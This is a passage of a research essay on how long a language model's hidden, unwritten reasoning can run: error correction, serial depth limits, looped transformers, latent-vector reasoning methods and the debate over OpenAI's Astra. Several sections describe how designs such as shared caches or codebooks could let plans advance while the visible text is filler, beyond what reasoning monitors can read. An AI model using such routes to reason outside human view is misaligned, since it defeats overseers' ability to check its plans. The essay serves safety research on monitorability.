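They also calculated how the later layer responds to small pushes, mainly in the directions in which the earlier layer had written most strongly. Many responses were close to $-1$, so the later layer cancelled the push almost completely. Others were around $+0.5$, so a push of 1 grew to about 1.5. The network therefore removes small errors in some directions and amplifies them in others.

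We would expect a response of $-1$ near an attractor, where small deviations vanish and the stored value stays, but also if the layer were deleting the stored value itself. Patrawala and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the two wrong ones. They did not test this. If they are right, this process could still help a plan by removing a wrong town, but only if the next layer has information that the earlier one lacked.

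Llama, OLMo and Qwen2 models show both plateaus and mutual correction, in which neighbouring layers oppose each other. GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus without this opposition, while Gemma shows only the opposition. Plateaus therefore don't seem to depend on this kind of correction.

### Cleaning up interference

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a prediction from a mathematical theory of *computation in superposition*. In this theory, a network computes more features than it has neurons, which is possible only because few features are active at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies features that are either on or off. The basic task is to determine, for every pair of features, whether both are on. A network can spread each answer over many neurons and average them, so that every neuron serves many pairs. Each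 answer is then slightly wrong, because other active features share some of its neurons.

If the next layer computes with these answers, it passes on their errors and adds interference of its own. Hänni and colleagues note that the error can grow exponentially with depth. To limit this, they insert a correction layer after every computing layer. The correction layer receives slightly distorted on-off values and outputs the same values with less distortion.

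The principle is easy to see in a rule from *Rotations in Superposition*, which needs only two ReLU neurons:

$$f(a) = \text{ReLU}(2a - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1.5)$$

Any reading below 0.25 becomes exactly 0, and any above 0.75 becomes exactly 1. In between, the rule doubles the distance from 0.5, so applying it repeatedly takes a reading of 0.4 to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. Errors disappear as long as they don't move the reading past 0.5.

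Hänni and colleagues prove that a network with correction layers can imitate a logical circuit whose depth is any fixed power of its width. The number of features per layer can grow roughly as the network's width to the power 1.5, so a network four times as wide can handle about eight times as many. But half of the layers only correct errors, so a network with 94 layers would have 47 left for the plan.

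Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, follow the errors from layer to layer, after finding that an earlier version of their calculation was wrong. They pack $T$ small circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, into one network that is $D$ neurons wide. Only $z$ circuits are active at a time. The active circuits leak a little signal into inactive ones that share their neurons, and in the next layer this returns to the active circuits as noise. Without suppression, each layer multiplies the error by about

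$$\sqrt{Td/D}$$

This is above 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network. But an inactive circuit can absorb small leaks without passing them on, because ReLU blocks negative inputs. The typical error in an active circuit at layer $l$ is then only about

$$\frac{d}{D}\sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,T}$$

For example, suppose a network 16,000 neurons wide contains 10,000 circuits of 4 neurons each, with one circuit active and a signal of size 1. Ignoring constant factors, as the formulas do, the error without suppression would be as large as the signal by layer 10. With suppression, it would be about 0.08 at layer 10 and 0.24 at layer 94. The error still grows, but with the square root of the depth instead of exponentially.

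The number of circuits that fit in a network of width $D$ is roughly proportional to $D^2/(z^2d^2)$, so doubling the width about quadruples it. A network can store far more features than it can compute with, since storage capacity grows exponentially with width. The limit on computation is the one that matters for a plan, because later steps have to compute with the stored results.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the scheme with weights set by hand. It packed 557 circuits of 4 neurons into a network 1,000 neurons wide. Each circuit had to rotate a small vector five times, once per layer. With one circuit active, the average circuit beat a trivial guess for the first four rotations, but all 557 did so only for the first two. The error also grew faster than the formula predicts. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let in more noise,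 which switched on more neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure". The network had thresholds for whether a circuit was on, but nothing to correct errors in the rotating vectors.

The predictions held when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004, and in this test it was about 0.009. So the correction works up to a certain load and then fails within a few layers. An error limit can therefore cause a sudden drop in accuracy that we would otherwise attribute to a depth limit. Reducing the number of circuits or widening the network would move this drop to longer plans, but adding layers would not.

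We don't know how closely trained language models follow this theory. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a small trained network that solved the task of Hänni and colleagues differently, with every neuron contributing to every answer. Limiting the spread of errors would not have helped that network, because nothing came after its single computing layer. Linsefors reports, as a preliminary result, that her one-layer networks also spread their circuits widely, but connected each circuit to few neurons once she added noise to the inputs. Connecting each circuit to few neurons is the theory's method for keeping noise out, so her result suggests that training can produce this protection when there is noise to remove.

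Real models may also contain far fewer circuits than they could hold. Early results by Bushnaq suggest that GPT-2 Small rarely has more independent pieces of circuitry than neurons in a layer, which is far below the theoretical limit. If so, interference would be weaker than in the hand-built test. However, Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that circuits with similar functions can produce errors that add up systematically, and a plan that repeats one kind of look-up may well use such circuits.

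### Premises 2 and 3 in a single forward pass

Premise 2 is true in the sense that every step leaves the latent state slightly inaccurate. But the small errors from rounding and interference change the result only if they exceed the result's margin. When a step outputs the wrong town, the cause is more likely to be imperfect learning or an unfamiliar input, and such errors occur on particular problems.

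This weakens the inference to premise 4. Suppose a model gets 1% of all steps wrong. If the errors are independent, half of all plans fail within 69 steps. If the errors all fall on 1% of problems, where every step goes wrong, 99% of plans succeed whatever their length. Real models are probably somewhere in between. A longer plan is more likely to need a look-up that the model has learned badly, so the success rate should still fall with length, but more slowly than if errors were independent.

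Premise 3 is too strong. Training produces networks that reduce small disturbances around familiar states, and the neuron blocks in an ordinary transformer can do this alone. The evidence doesn't show that they reduce every disturbance, and they wouldn't correct a wrong result that looks like a valid one.

These experiments also measured the next token or the running total as a whole, rather than an intermediate result in a chain of dependent steps. A more direct test would push the state for "Hazel" part of the way towards "Fern" after layer 2 and check, layer by layer, whether it moves back. Repeating this with larger pushes would show how large an error the network can correct. Comparing that limit with the errors that occur without a push would then give an estimate of how many steps the result can stay correct.

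## How many dependent steps fit between two readable words

A network can use a result such as "Hazel" only in the layers after the one that computes it, however well it protects that result from errors. In an ordinary transformer, a plan still unfinished at the last layer has to continue in the text the model writes or stop. This depth limit could end hidden plans before errors do. To test this, we need a measure of depth that works for any design and a way to convert it into steps of a plan.

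### Counting operations

The number of layers in a network depends on where its designers draw the boundaries between them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind count dependent steps by *circuit depth* instead. They treat the network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that work in parallel don't add to the depth, so circuit depth measures how long the calculation would take with unlimited processors.

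A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. A table listing the output for every possible input would be shallow but extremely large, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circuits whose size grows faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters.

Their worked example is a network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four ReLU neurons each, and outputs one number:

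| Part | Operations in a row | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | multiply the input by a weight, apply ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second layer | multiply four inputs by weights, add the four products, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | multiply four inputs by weights, add the four products | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Adding four products has depth 2 because each gate adds only two numbers. The circuit first adds two pairs and then adds the two sums. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up, so a sum of 4,096 numbers has a depth of only 12. Widening a model therefore adds little depth, and most of its depth comes from its number of layers.

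Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn depth into *opaque serial depth* by marking some points in the circuit as readable and counting only the longest path between two of them. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the count restarts at each token.

Upper bounds calculated by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, are 4,490 dependent steps for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Each bound is for the longest text the model accepts, but text length has little effect, since doubling it adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

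These figures count individual operations, such as a single multiplication, rather than reasoning steps. Finding the road into Maple, for example, means comparing Maple with the destination of every road on the map and copying the matching origin, which takes a long series of multiplications and additions. The figures are also upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and there is no practical way to find the shallowest.

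Depth figures also depend on the counting rules. The 2026 essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites Fabien Roger's estimate that one forward pass of GPT-3 involves about 400 operations in a row, while a formula from Redwood Research gives about 8,000. So a depth of 11,662 is informative only when compared with another model's depth counted the same way.

### Redwood's version

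Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are readable. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point alone, and whether training shaped that point mainly to resemble human writing. Redwood turned the second test into a fixed rule. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, its vocabulary has not since gained symbols that people can't understand, and developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as encoded activations.

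Under this rule, a model's chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training gradually turns it into gibberish. Redwood accepts this because its measure can then be calculated from the design and training recipe before training starts, when a company can still choose a different design. But a low depth by this measure doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

Redwood also allows a gate to be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and limits the circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

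$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil\log_2 \text{width}\rceil + \lceil\log_2 \text{text length}\rceil + 17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. The measure has flaws that Redwood acknowledges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gets a high figure because of long series of very small calculations that probably contribute little to reasoning.

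### Sixteen steps

A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 6,880 by Redwood's formula. If each step of a plan takes five layers, the model can fit 16 steps between two tokens, with 430 operations in each. Five layers per step is an assumption, since nobody has measured this for plans in large models.

With an error rate of 1% per step, all 16 steps succeed 85% of the time. Half of such plans would fail only if the error rate exceeded 4.2%. In this model, depth therefore limits the length of plans before errors do.

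Correcting errors would make the depth limit stricter. If correction takes 31% of the layers, as in the construction for noisy gates that Hajek and Weller describe, 55 layers remain, enough for 11 steps. Without correction, an 11-step plan would succeed 90% of the time. Correction would therefore make these shorter plans somewhat more reliable but rule out all plans of 12 to 16 steps.

The result changes if each step takes fewer layers. At one layer per step, as in the road network, the 80-layer model could fit 80 steps. There would be a 45% chance that all 80 succeed, so the two limits would be nearly equal.

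### Which plans can be shortened

Depth limits how many operations a network can do in a row, but a clever method may need fewer of these than the plan has steps. On maps where only one road leads into each town, every town's position can look up the previous town at the same time. In the next round, each position reads what the previous town's position found, which gives it the town two roads back. The next round reaches four roads back, then eight, so sixteen rounds would cover a route of 32,768 roads. The architecture doesn't rule this method out, but a network has to learn it, and the road network mostly climbed one road at a time.

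Complexity theory studies which problems have such shortcuts. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) prove that if a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision must answer immediately, it can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can. These circuits can't even determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. If the transformer can first write $T$ intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can. In their experiments, written reasoning greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as composing permutations or repeatedly squaring a number, especially for transformers with few layers.

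Planning in general probably has no shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve this kind of planning problem. A plan that must allow for what might go wrong at each stage is therefore harder to compress than a route on a map.

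However, these theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so we can't use them to determine whether an 80-layer model can handle a particular 20-step plan. *How concerned should we be* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of argument. They agreed that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". This is an informal report of expert opinion, but the doubling method supports it, since 16 rounds are enough for some very long plans.

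### Designs that allow more depth

A company can also raise the limit by changing the network's design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how opaque serial depth grows in several designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the width, and $K$ the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Depth grows at most in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
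| Recurrent network, which carries a state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that feeds its final activations back in as the next input | $L K(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model with a lasting memory of stored activations | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In an ordinary transformer, the chain of dependent steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. In a recurrent network, each new token can extend the chain. If a model feeds its activations back into itself for 1,000 hidden steps, the chain becomes 1,000 times as long as in a single forward pass. A model with lasting memory can read an old result, work on it and store it again, so the chain can continue across separate conversations.

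Redwood notes that Mamba is an exception among recurrent networks. It normally updates its state one token at a time, but each update multiplies the state and adds something to it, and two such updates in a row are equivalent to a single one of the same kind. A circuit can therefore merge the updates in pairs and calculate the same result with depth that grows only with the logarithm of the text length. But Chung and colleagues proved that updates of this kind can't both preserve several stored states and correct errors between them, and the nonlinear updates that can do both generally can't be merged. So the recurrent networks that can best preserve a long plan also have the most depth to carry one out.

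### Looped transformers

A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes several models that anyone can download in a September 2026 article. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 layers in a row. Ouro-Thinking runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Huginn, an experimental 2025 model by Geiping and colleagues, has only eight layers but can repeat the middle four up to 64 times, for a total of 260.

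Looping also lets earlier layers use results from later ones. If a model finds "Hazel" only in layer 70 of 80, an ordinary forward pass leaves ten layers to use it, but a second loop makes it available to all 80. The repeated layers share their weights, so a look-up that the model has learned once is available in every loop, along with any flaw in it.

The next table extends the 80-layer example to more loops, with the same error rate of 1%. The last column shows the results if correction takes 31% of the layers and removes every error.

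| Loops | Layers in a row | Steps without correction | Chance that all of them succeed | Steps with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 16 | 85% | 11 |
| 2 | 160 | 32 | 72% | 22 |
| 4 | 320 | 64 | 53% | 44 |
| 8 | 640 | 128 | 28% | 88 |
| 32 | 2,560 | 512 | 0.6% | 353 |

Between four and five loops, errors replace depth as the main limit on the number of dependent steps. Beyond that, more loops help much less unless the model also corrects its errors, and correction becomes worth the layers it uses. An error limit would therefore matter most in the designs that safety researchers worry about most, if the network has not learned to correct itself.

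It is uncertain how far companies can increase the number of loops. Huginn's performance on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off after about eight loops, though mathematics and programming benefited from more. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop wasn't worth the extra computation. According to a literature summary that an AI model wrote for *How concerned should we be*, loop counts have fallen as looped models have grown, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, uses two loops. None of these models is close in size to the leading commercial ones.

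According to the same essay, a looped model is no harder to oversee than an ordinary model of equal depth, because 32 layers run twice allow no more dependent steps between two readable words than 64 layers run once. But a company may be able to raise a looped model's loop count with little or no retraining, while it can't add layers to a finished ordinary model.

### Sharing stored activations between loops

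So far, each token has had a fixed number of loops. This limits the chain, but the limit depends on how the model stores its work. A model keeps a *cache* of what attention needs from earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to recalculate everything for each new token. A looped model usually keeps a separate cache for each loop, so loop 1 at the current token reads only what loop 1 stored at earlier tokens. Results then still move only upward, as in an ordinary transformer.

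Separate caches take up a lot of memory, and sharing them saves some of it. Suppose a model runs eight loops per token but has cache space for only four, so loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 6 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. At the next token, loop 1 reads the result that loop 5 produced at the previous token. The model can continue computing from that result even though it never passed through a readable token. Each token therefore adds four loops to the chain of dependent steps. After 100 tokens, the chain could be about 400 loops long, although the model runs only eight loops per token.

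In this design, the words in between could be harmless filler while the plan advances in the cache. Geiping and colleagues describe such a scheme for Huginn and say it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. However, sharing a cache can reduce accuracy. When Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one between their two loops, the model got worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

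### What is public about Astra

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model would also make less of its thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, identified the technique as looping in part of the model. He reported that OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible.

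Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded in a post on X, which Raschka reproduces. He wrote that "the depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that written reasoning was getting harder to monitor for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes.

The statement neither confirms nor denies looping. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses some, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit. *How concerned should we be* guesses three or four loops. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but not the architecture. Kahn reported that Pachocki promised more details. A few days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributed the loss of monitorability partly to better pretraining,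 which makes models more capable without written reasoning, but he did not describe Astra's design. The technology news site The Stack reported that OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused the loss.

If "depth" means the longest chain before each token, Pachocki's statement is reassuring about Astra as OpenAI runs it now. A model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 would have room for at most twice as many steps, assuming each step takes the same number of layers. But OpenAI has not said whether it measured depth per token or over a whole response, and the two could differ enormously if the model shares caches. There is no public evidence that Astra shares caches in this way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood also asked whether the depth is a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up.

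A comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't rule out a large recent increase in depth. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI has not published its number of layers. If Astra's predecessor was half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, both are within a factor of two of GPT-4, yet Astra is four times as deep as its predecessor. Astra can solve much harder problems than its predecessor without writing anything, but the published figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from depth.

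## Models that feed their hidden states back into themselves

A model that feeds its activations back into its first layer can run a chain of dependent steps as long as its designers want. The number of layers then no longer limits the length of a hidden plan, so if errors accumulate fast enough to matter, the effect should appear in these models. Researchers have tested this mainly on small models trained to solve puzzles without writing out their steps.

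### How Coconut and CODI replace written steps

A model's *hidden state* is the running total from which it picks its next token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model uses its hidden state as the next input instead of picking a token. The model does this a fixed number of times, usually six, and then answers in words. GPT-2, the small model used in most of the experiments, has 12 layers, so feeding back six hidden states allows seven passes, or 84 layers in a row.

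Nobody knows what the right vectors look like, so a trainer can't show the model examples of them. Coconut starts from written solutions instead. The model first learns to write out every step. In the next stage, one or two fed-back vectors replace the first written step, and the model learns to write the rest. Later stages replace the remaining steps in the same way, one at a time, until the model writes only the answer. The model is scored only on the words that remain, so the vectors come to hold whatever helps it produce those words.

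CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), does this in a single stage. The same network acts as a teacher, which writes out the solution to each training problem, and as a student, which feeds back six vectors and then answers. Training pushes the student's activations at the token just before the answer towards the teacher's, in every layer, because the teacher's activations at that point reflect the whole written solution. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's text so that the teacher couldn't copy the result from it. When they kept it in, the student's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

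### Noise or training?

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and on ProsQA, a search puzzle. In ProsQA the model gets invented facts of the form "every A is a B" and must find a route through them to decide which of two categories someone belongs to, so guessing gives 50%. Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning, but 97.0% on ProsQA, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning.

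Zou and colleagues attribute both results to a vector's ability to represent several routes at once, which helps with search. But because the vector is never narrowed to one result, small errors build up and corrupt the arithmetic.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* by keeping the fed-back vectors and changing the training. They trained GPT-2 with both methods. They also trained a control on Coconut's schedule, but with learned filler tokens in place of the vectors, so nothing returned from the top of the network to the bottom. After training, they removed the vectors or fillers from the models.

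| Training | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, vectors or fillers removed | Search | Search, vectors or fillers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 41.9% | – | 79.0% | – |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Coconut's schedule with fillers | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

The contrast disappears with CODI, which feeds back vectors just as Coconut does but performs like written reasoning on both tasks. Shen and colleagues had found the same for arithmetic, where CODI scored 43.7% and written reasoning scored 44.1%. The advantage in search appears even without feedback. Hao and colleagues' own controls had already suggested this, since GPT-2 reached 95.5% on ProsQA after the same gradual schedule with neither vectors nor fillers. Because the schedule produces the advantage, the advantage is poor evidence that vectors are good at keeping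 routes open.

Noise could still explain Coconut's deficit if CODI's training makes the vectors less noisy. If we treat the ratio of Coconut's 34.1 to 42.9 as the chance that a solution is still intact after six vectors, each vector spoils 3.8% of solutions. The same calculation for CODI on GPT-2 gives about 0.2%, which we can't distinguish from zero with only 1,319 test questions. So even if noise did cause Coconut's deficit, better training removed nearly all of it in a network of the same size.

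The effect of model size is less clear. Compared with answering directly, Coconut raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 26.0% to 31.7%, but that of an 8-billion-parameter model only from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suspect that extensive training on language makes the switch to vectors harder. These runs were also short and used only one vector per written step. With CODI, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from 30.9% to 55.6%, well above the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Coconut. Written reasoning still did better, at 61.6%. If errors caused the whole gap, the loss would be 1.7% per vector, but training could explain some or all of it.

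### Do the vectors carry the steps?

A correct answer doesn't show that the network worked through a chain. In the search puzzles, removing the vectors made almost no difference, so the networks had found the answer some other way. Zou and colleagues found that noise did Coconut much less harm on ProsQA than on arithmetic, and concluded that search tolerates small deviations. A simpler explanation is that the network hardly uses the vectors on ProsQA, so noise in them does little harm. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar test with strong noise. Most methods kept their accuracy on ProsQA, while the accuracy of Coconut on a Llama model fell from about 34% to about 20% on GSM8K.

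The vectors clearly matter in arithmetic, but the drop from 35.7% to 7.7% exaggerates how much, because a network trained with six vectors is in an unfamiliar situation without them. GPT-2 trained to answer directly gets 16.5%. The control with fillers is a fairer comparison, and by that measure feedback adds about nine percentage points.

Researchers can also convert a fed-back vector into token scores and look for intermediate results. Among problems that CODI solved, Shen and colleagues found the expected results in 97.1% of those with one intermediate step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. This decline need not reflect compounding error. Because the model solved all these problems, it either didn't need the missing results or held them in a form that this method can't read. Aswal and colleagues found readable intermediate results even more often in the control with fillers, which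 solves fewer problems.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which every intermediate result is known. The network starts with a number and works through a list. At each step, it multiplies its current result by the next number in the list, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the starting number is 7, the multipliers 12 and 4 give 35 and then 41. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI model with six vectors on lists of different lengths.

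With two multipliers, the network held the intermediate result in its vectors. To test whether it used that result, Liang and Pan changed the first multiplier, which made the intermediate result wrong, and then pasted in activations from the original run. Pasting at the marker just before the first vector could restore the right answer every time. Pasting at the first vector worked about 80% of the time, and pasting at the third vector or later never worked. With three multipliers, both intermediate results appeared in the vectors, but with four to 31 multipliers, only the last one or two did.

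The network could do this because the early numbers hardly affect the result after a few steps. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, whatever the earlier number was, and 29 of the 49 possible multipliers similarly turn some different numbers into the same remainder. Liang and Pan prevented this by dividing by a prime number such as 41, so that different remainders always stay different after multiplication and the network has to carry the full result through every step. Accuracy fell sharply, and on the longer lists even the last intermediate result disappeared from the vectors.

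Noise doesn't explain this failure, because there was no readable running result for it to corrupt. The network may have had too few layers, since with three layers and six vectors a calculation can pass through only 21 layers in a row, or training may not have found the method. Giving the network up to 20 vectors didn't produce longer chains, but Liang and Pan tried this with division by 50, where a short calculation is usually good enough, so training does little to reward a long one. The longest chain they saw the network carry out in full had three steps.

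*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed models throughout training and found that their answers stopped responding to changes in the required steps when the reasoning became fully latent. Writing out steps had apparently kept the models following the required chain of reasoning.

### Chess with random vectors

A larger model can also learn to ignore what its vectors contain. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) taught Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves after feeding four vectors back into itself. He then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding legal and strong moves. Before and after the reinforcement learning, he replaced the vectors and counted the model's legal moves in 100 positions.

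| What the model receives in place of its vectors | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Its own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of normal size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Random vectors worked as well as the model's own, so the vectors carried no information about the board that the model needed. Zeros probably hurt performance so much because the model had never received such an input. Reinforcement learning improved the weights and made the model more robust, but it didn't teach it to use the vectors. In every version, the model chose the chess engine's top-ranked move only 9% or 10% of the time.

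In Kshirsagar's results, 46% of moves were legal with two vectors, 48% with four and only 19% with six. The vectors held no plan for errors to destroy, so the drop at six isn't evidence of an error limit, though it looks like one. Each pair of vectors replaced a section of written explanation, so the model may have needed the third section or failed to adapt to losing it.

### When extra steps undo a correct answer

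Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, stopped six trained models after each fed-back vector and made them answer. The models sometimes had the right answer early and lost it by the end. For CODI on GPT-2, accuracy on GSM8K was 42.1% after all six vectors. Stopping at the best point for each problem would have given 47.0%, with fewer vectors on average. Some of this difference is luck, since a model that changes its answer several times has several chances to be right. A separate predictor that decided when to stop, without knowing the correct answer, reached 43.4%. The predictor's largest gain was on easier arithmetic with Coconut, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 78.9%.

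Extra steps still helped on average. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.6% with four vectors to 41.2% with five and 42.1% with six. These models seem to lack an attractor at the finished answer. Once the network has found "Cedar", further passes should leave it unchanged, but nothing in the training taught the network to do this. The reversals are therefore evidence that nothing restores a corrupted state in this kind of model, which is premise 3. They don't require random noise, because an unnecessary pass can overturn an answer by itself.

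*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a more direct test of accumulation, in a model that feeds back vectors while reasoning about images. The researchers knew which vectors the model should produce, so they could supply correct ones for the first few steps and let the model continue. They measured how closely its next vectors matched the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the model relied on its own vectors throughout, the match fell from 0.484 at the first vector to 0.430 at the seventh. With six correct vectors supplied, the seventh reached 0.478. Accumulated errors therefore lowered the match by only about 0.05 over six steps, while the first vector was already far from correct. Preventing accumulation would improve this model much less than teaching it to produce one good vector.

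Long chains of vectors are rare in this research, partly because adding more vectors has helped little. Shen and colleagues found that both Coconut and CODI did best with six. They suggest that most of the problems need no more than six steps and that longer chains are harder to train, because the learning signal from the answer has to travel back through every pass. Hao and colleagues saw this difficulty when they replaced each written step with three vectors instead of two. The training error jumped, and the results became worse and less consistent.

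### What choosing a token resets

According to the relay argument, choosing a token resets small errors. Zou and colleagues' guarantee is true almost by definition, because it covers only errors too small to change the choice, but they also show how large an error must be to change it. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 99%, that token's score is at least 4.6 above the runner-up's, and an error has to close this gap to change the choice. At 60%, the gap may be as small as 0.4. The reset therefore protects confident steps much better than uncertain ones.

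It also doesn't clear every error, because later passes can still attend to the activations computed for earlier tokens, including any errors that built up over the layers below.

A written token stays in the model's input exactly as written, even if it is wrong. If the model writes "Fern", the new input no longer shows that Hazel was almost as likely, though attention might recover this from the earlier position. Hao and colleagues saw the consequences on ProsQA, where the model that reasoned in writing would commit to a route too early, reach a dead end, and then invent a fact to continue or finish at the wrong category. A model can notice such a mistake in its text and go back, but this one often failed to.

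Chen and colleagues tested the reset on a Coconut model trained for these search puzzles. Partway through its latent reasoning, they converted the current vector into its most likely token, added that token to the input, and let the model continue with vectors. This clearly delayed its progress towards the right answer. Disturbing the vector by a similar amount without choosing a token left most of the progress intact. So this model could tolerate some noise, but losing the alternatives hurt it. A reset helps when the current result is settled, as in most arithmetic, but can do harm while the model is still comparing routes.

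*CoLT* (2026) reports that a model reasoning in vectors lost less accuracy than one reasoning in text when its images were blurred or its questions contained spelling mistakes. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), reports the opposite for deliberate attacks. Five tokens chosen to mislead the model cut accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 3.9% for CODI, which reasons in vectors, but only from 40.7% to 25.3% for a Llama model that wrote out its reasoning. Neither experiment measures how errors grow from one step to the next.

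### Snapping vectors to a fixed list

A network could get the benefit of a reset without writing words by rounding each vector to the nearest entry in a learned list, called a *codebook*. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a design that does this with a codebook built from written solutions. While building the codebook, the researchers add random noise to the vectors before choosing an entry, which makes the choices more stable and uses more of the list. This resembles the rounding that lets a noisy memory last, but the aim is to make reasoning compact and readable rather than to lengthen it.

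Other recent designs use similar tools for different purposes. *Efficient Latent Reasoning for Vision-Language Model via Dynamics-Aware Quantization and Distillation* (2026) uses codebooks to save memory. Increasing the number of vectors from 6 to 12 improved the model's accuracy by only 1.22%. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) adds noise to hidden states during reinforcement learning so that the model tries more varied solutions.

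Kshirsagar combined snapping with noise in one version of the chess model. Each pass added noise to the scores of the 20 most likely tokens, picked the highest-scoring one, and fed back its embedding instead of the raw vector. The share of legal moves rose from 44% to 50% during reinforcement learning, while the version that fed back raw vectors reached 61%. The result is weak evidence about error correction, because the vectors held no useful information to preserve and the model had learned to take raw vectors as input.

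None of these results shows that snapping or training with noise lets a model use more steps. The best sign that it might is still the *SCOPE* experiment, in which discrete key tokens kept intermediate results readable at every depth.

If snapping does lengthen chains, the resulting reasoning could be hard to oversee, because codebook entries don't have to be words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* includes a decoder that turns the codes back into text, but the decoder takes no part in the reasoning. A developer who cared only about performance could leave it out, and snapping would still correct the model's errors at every step.

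## Whether training can produce longer hidden plans

The longest chain that Liang and Pan saw a network complete had three steps, although the network's calculations could pass through 21 layers in a row. Extra layers or passes allow longer hidden plans only if the network learns to use them during training. To measure what a network has learned, researchers need problems that take a known number of steps and that it can't solve by guessing or by a crude rule.

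### A map without clues

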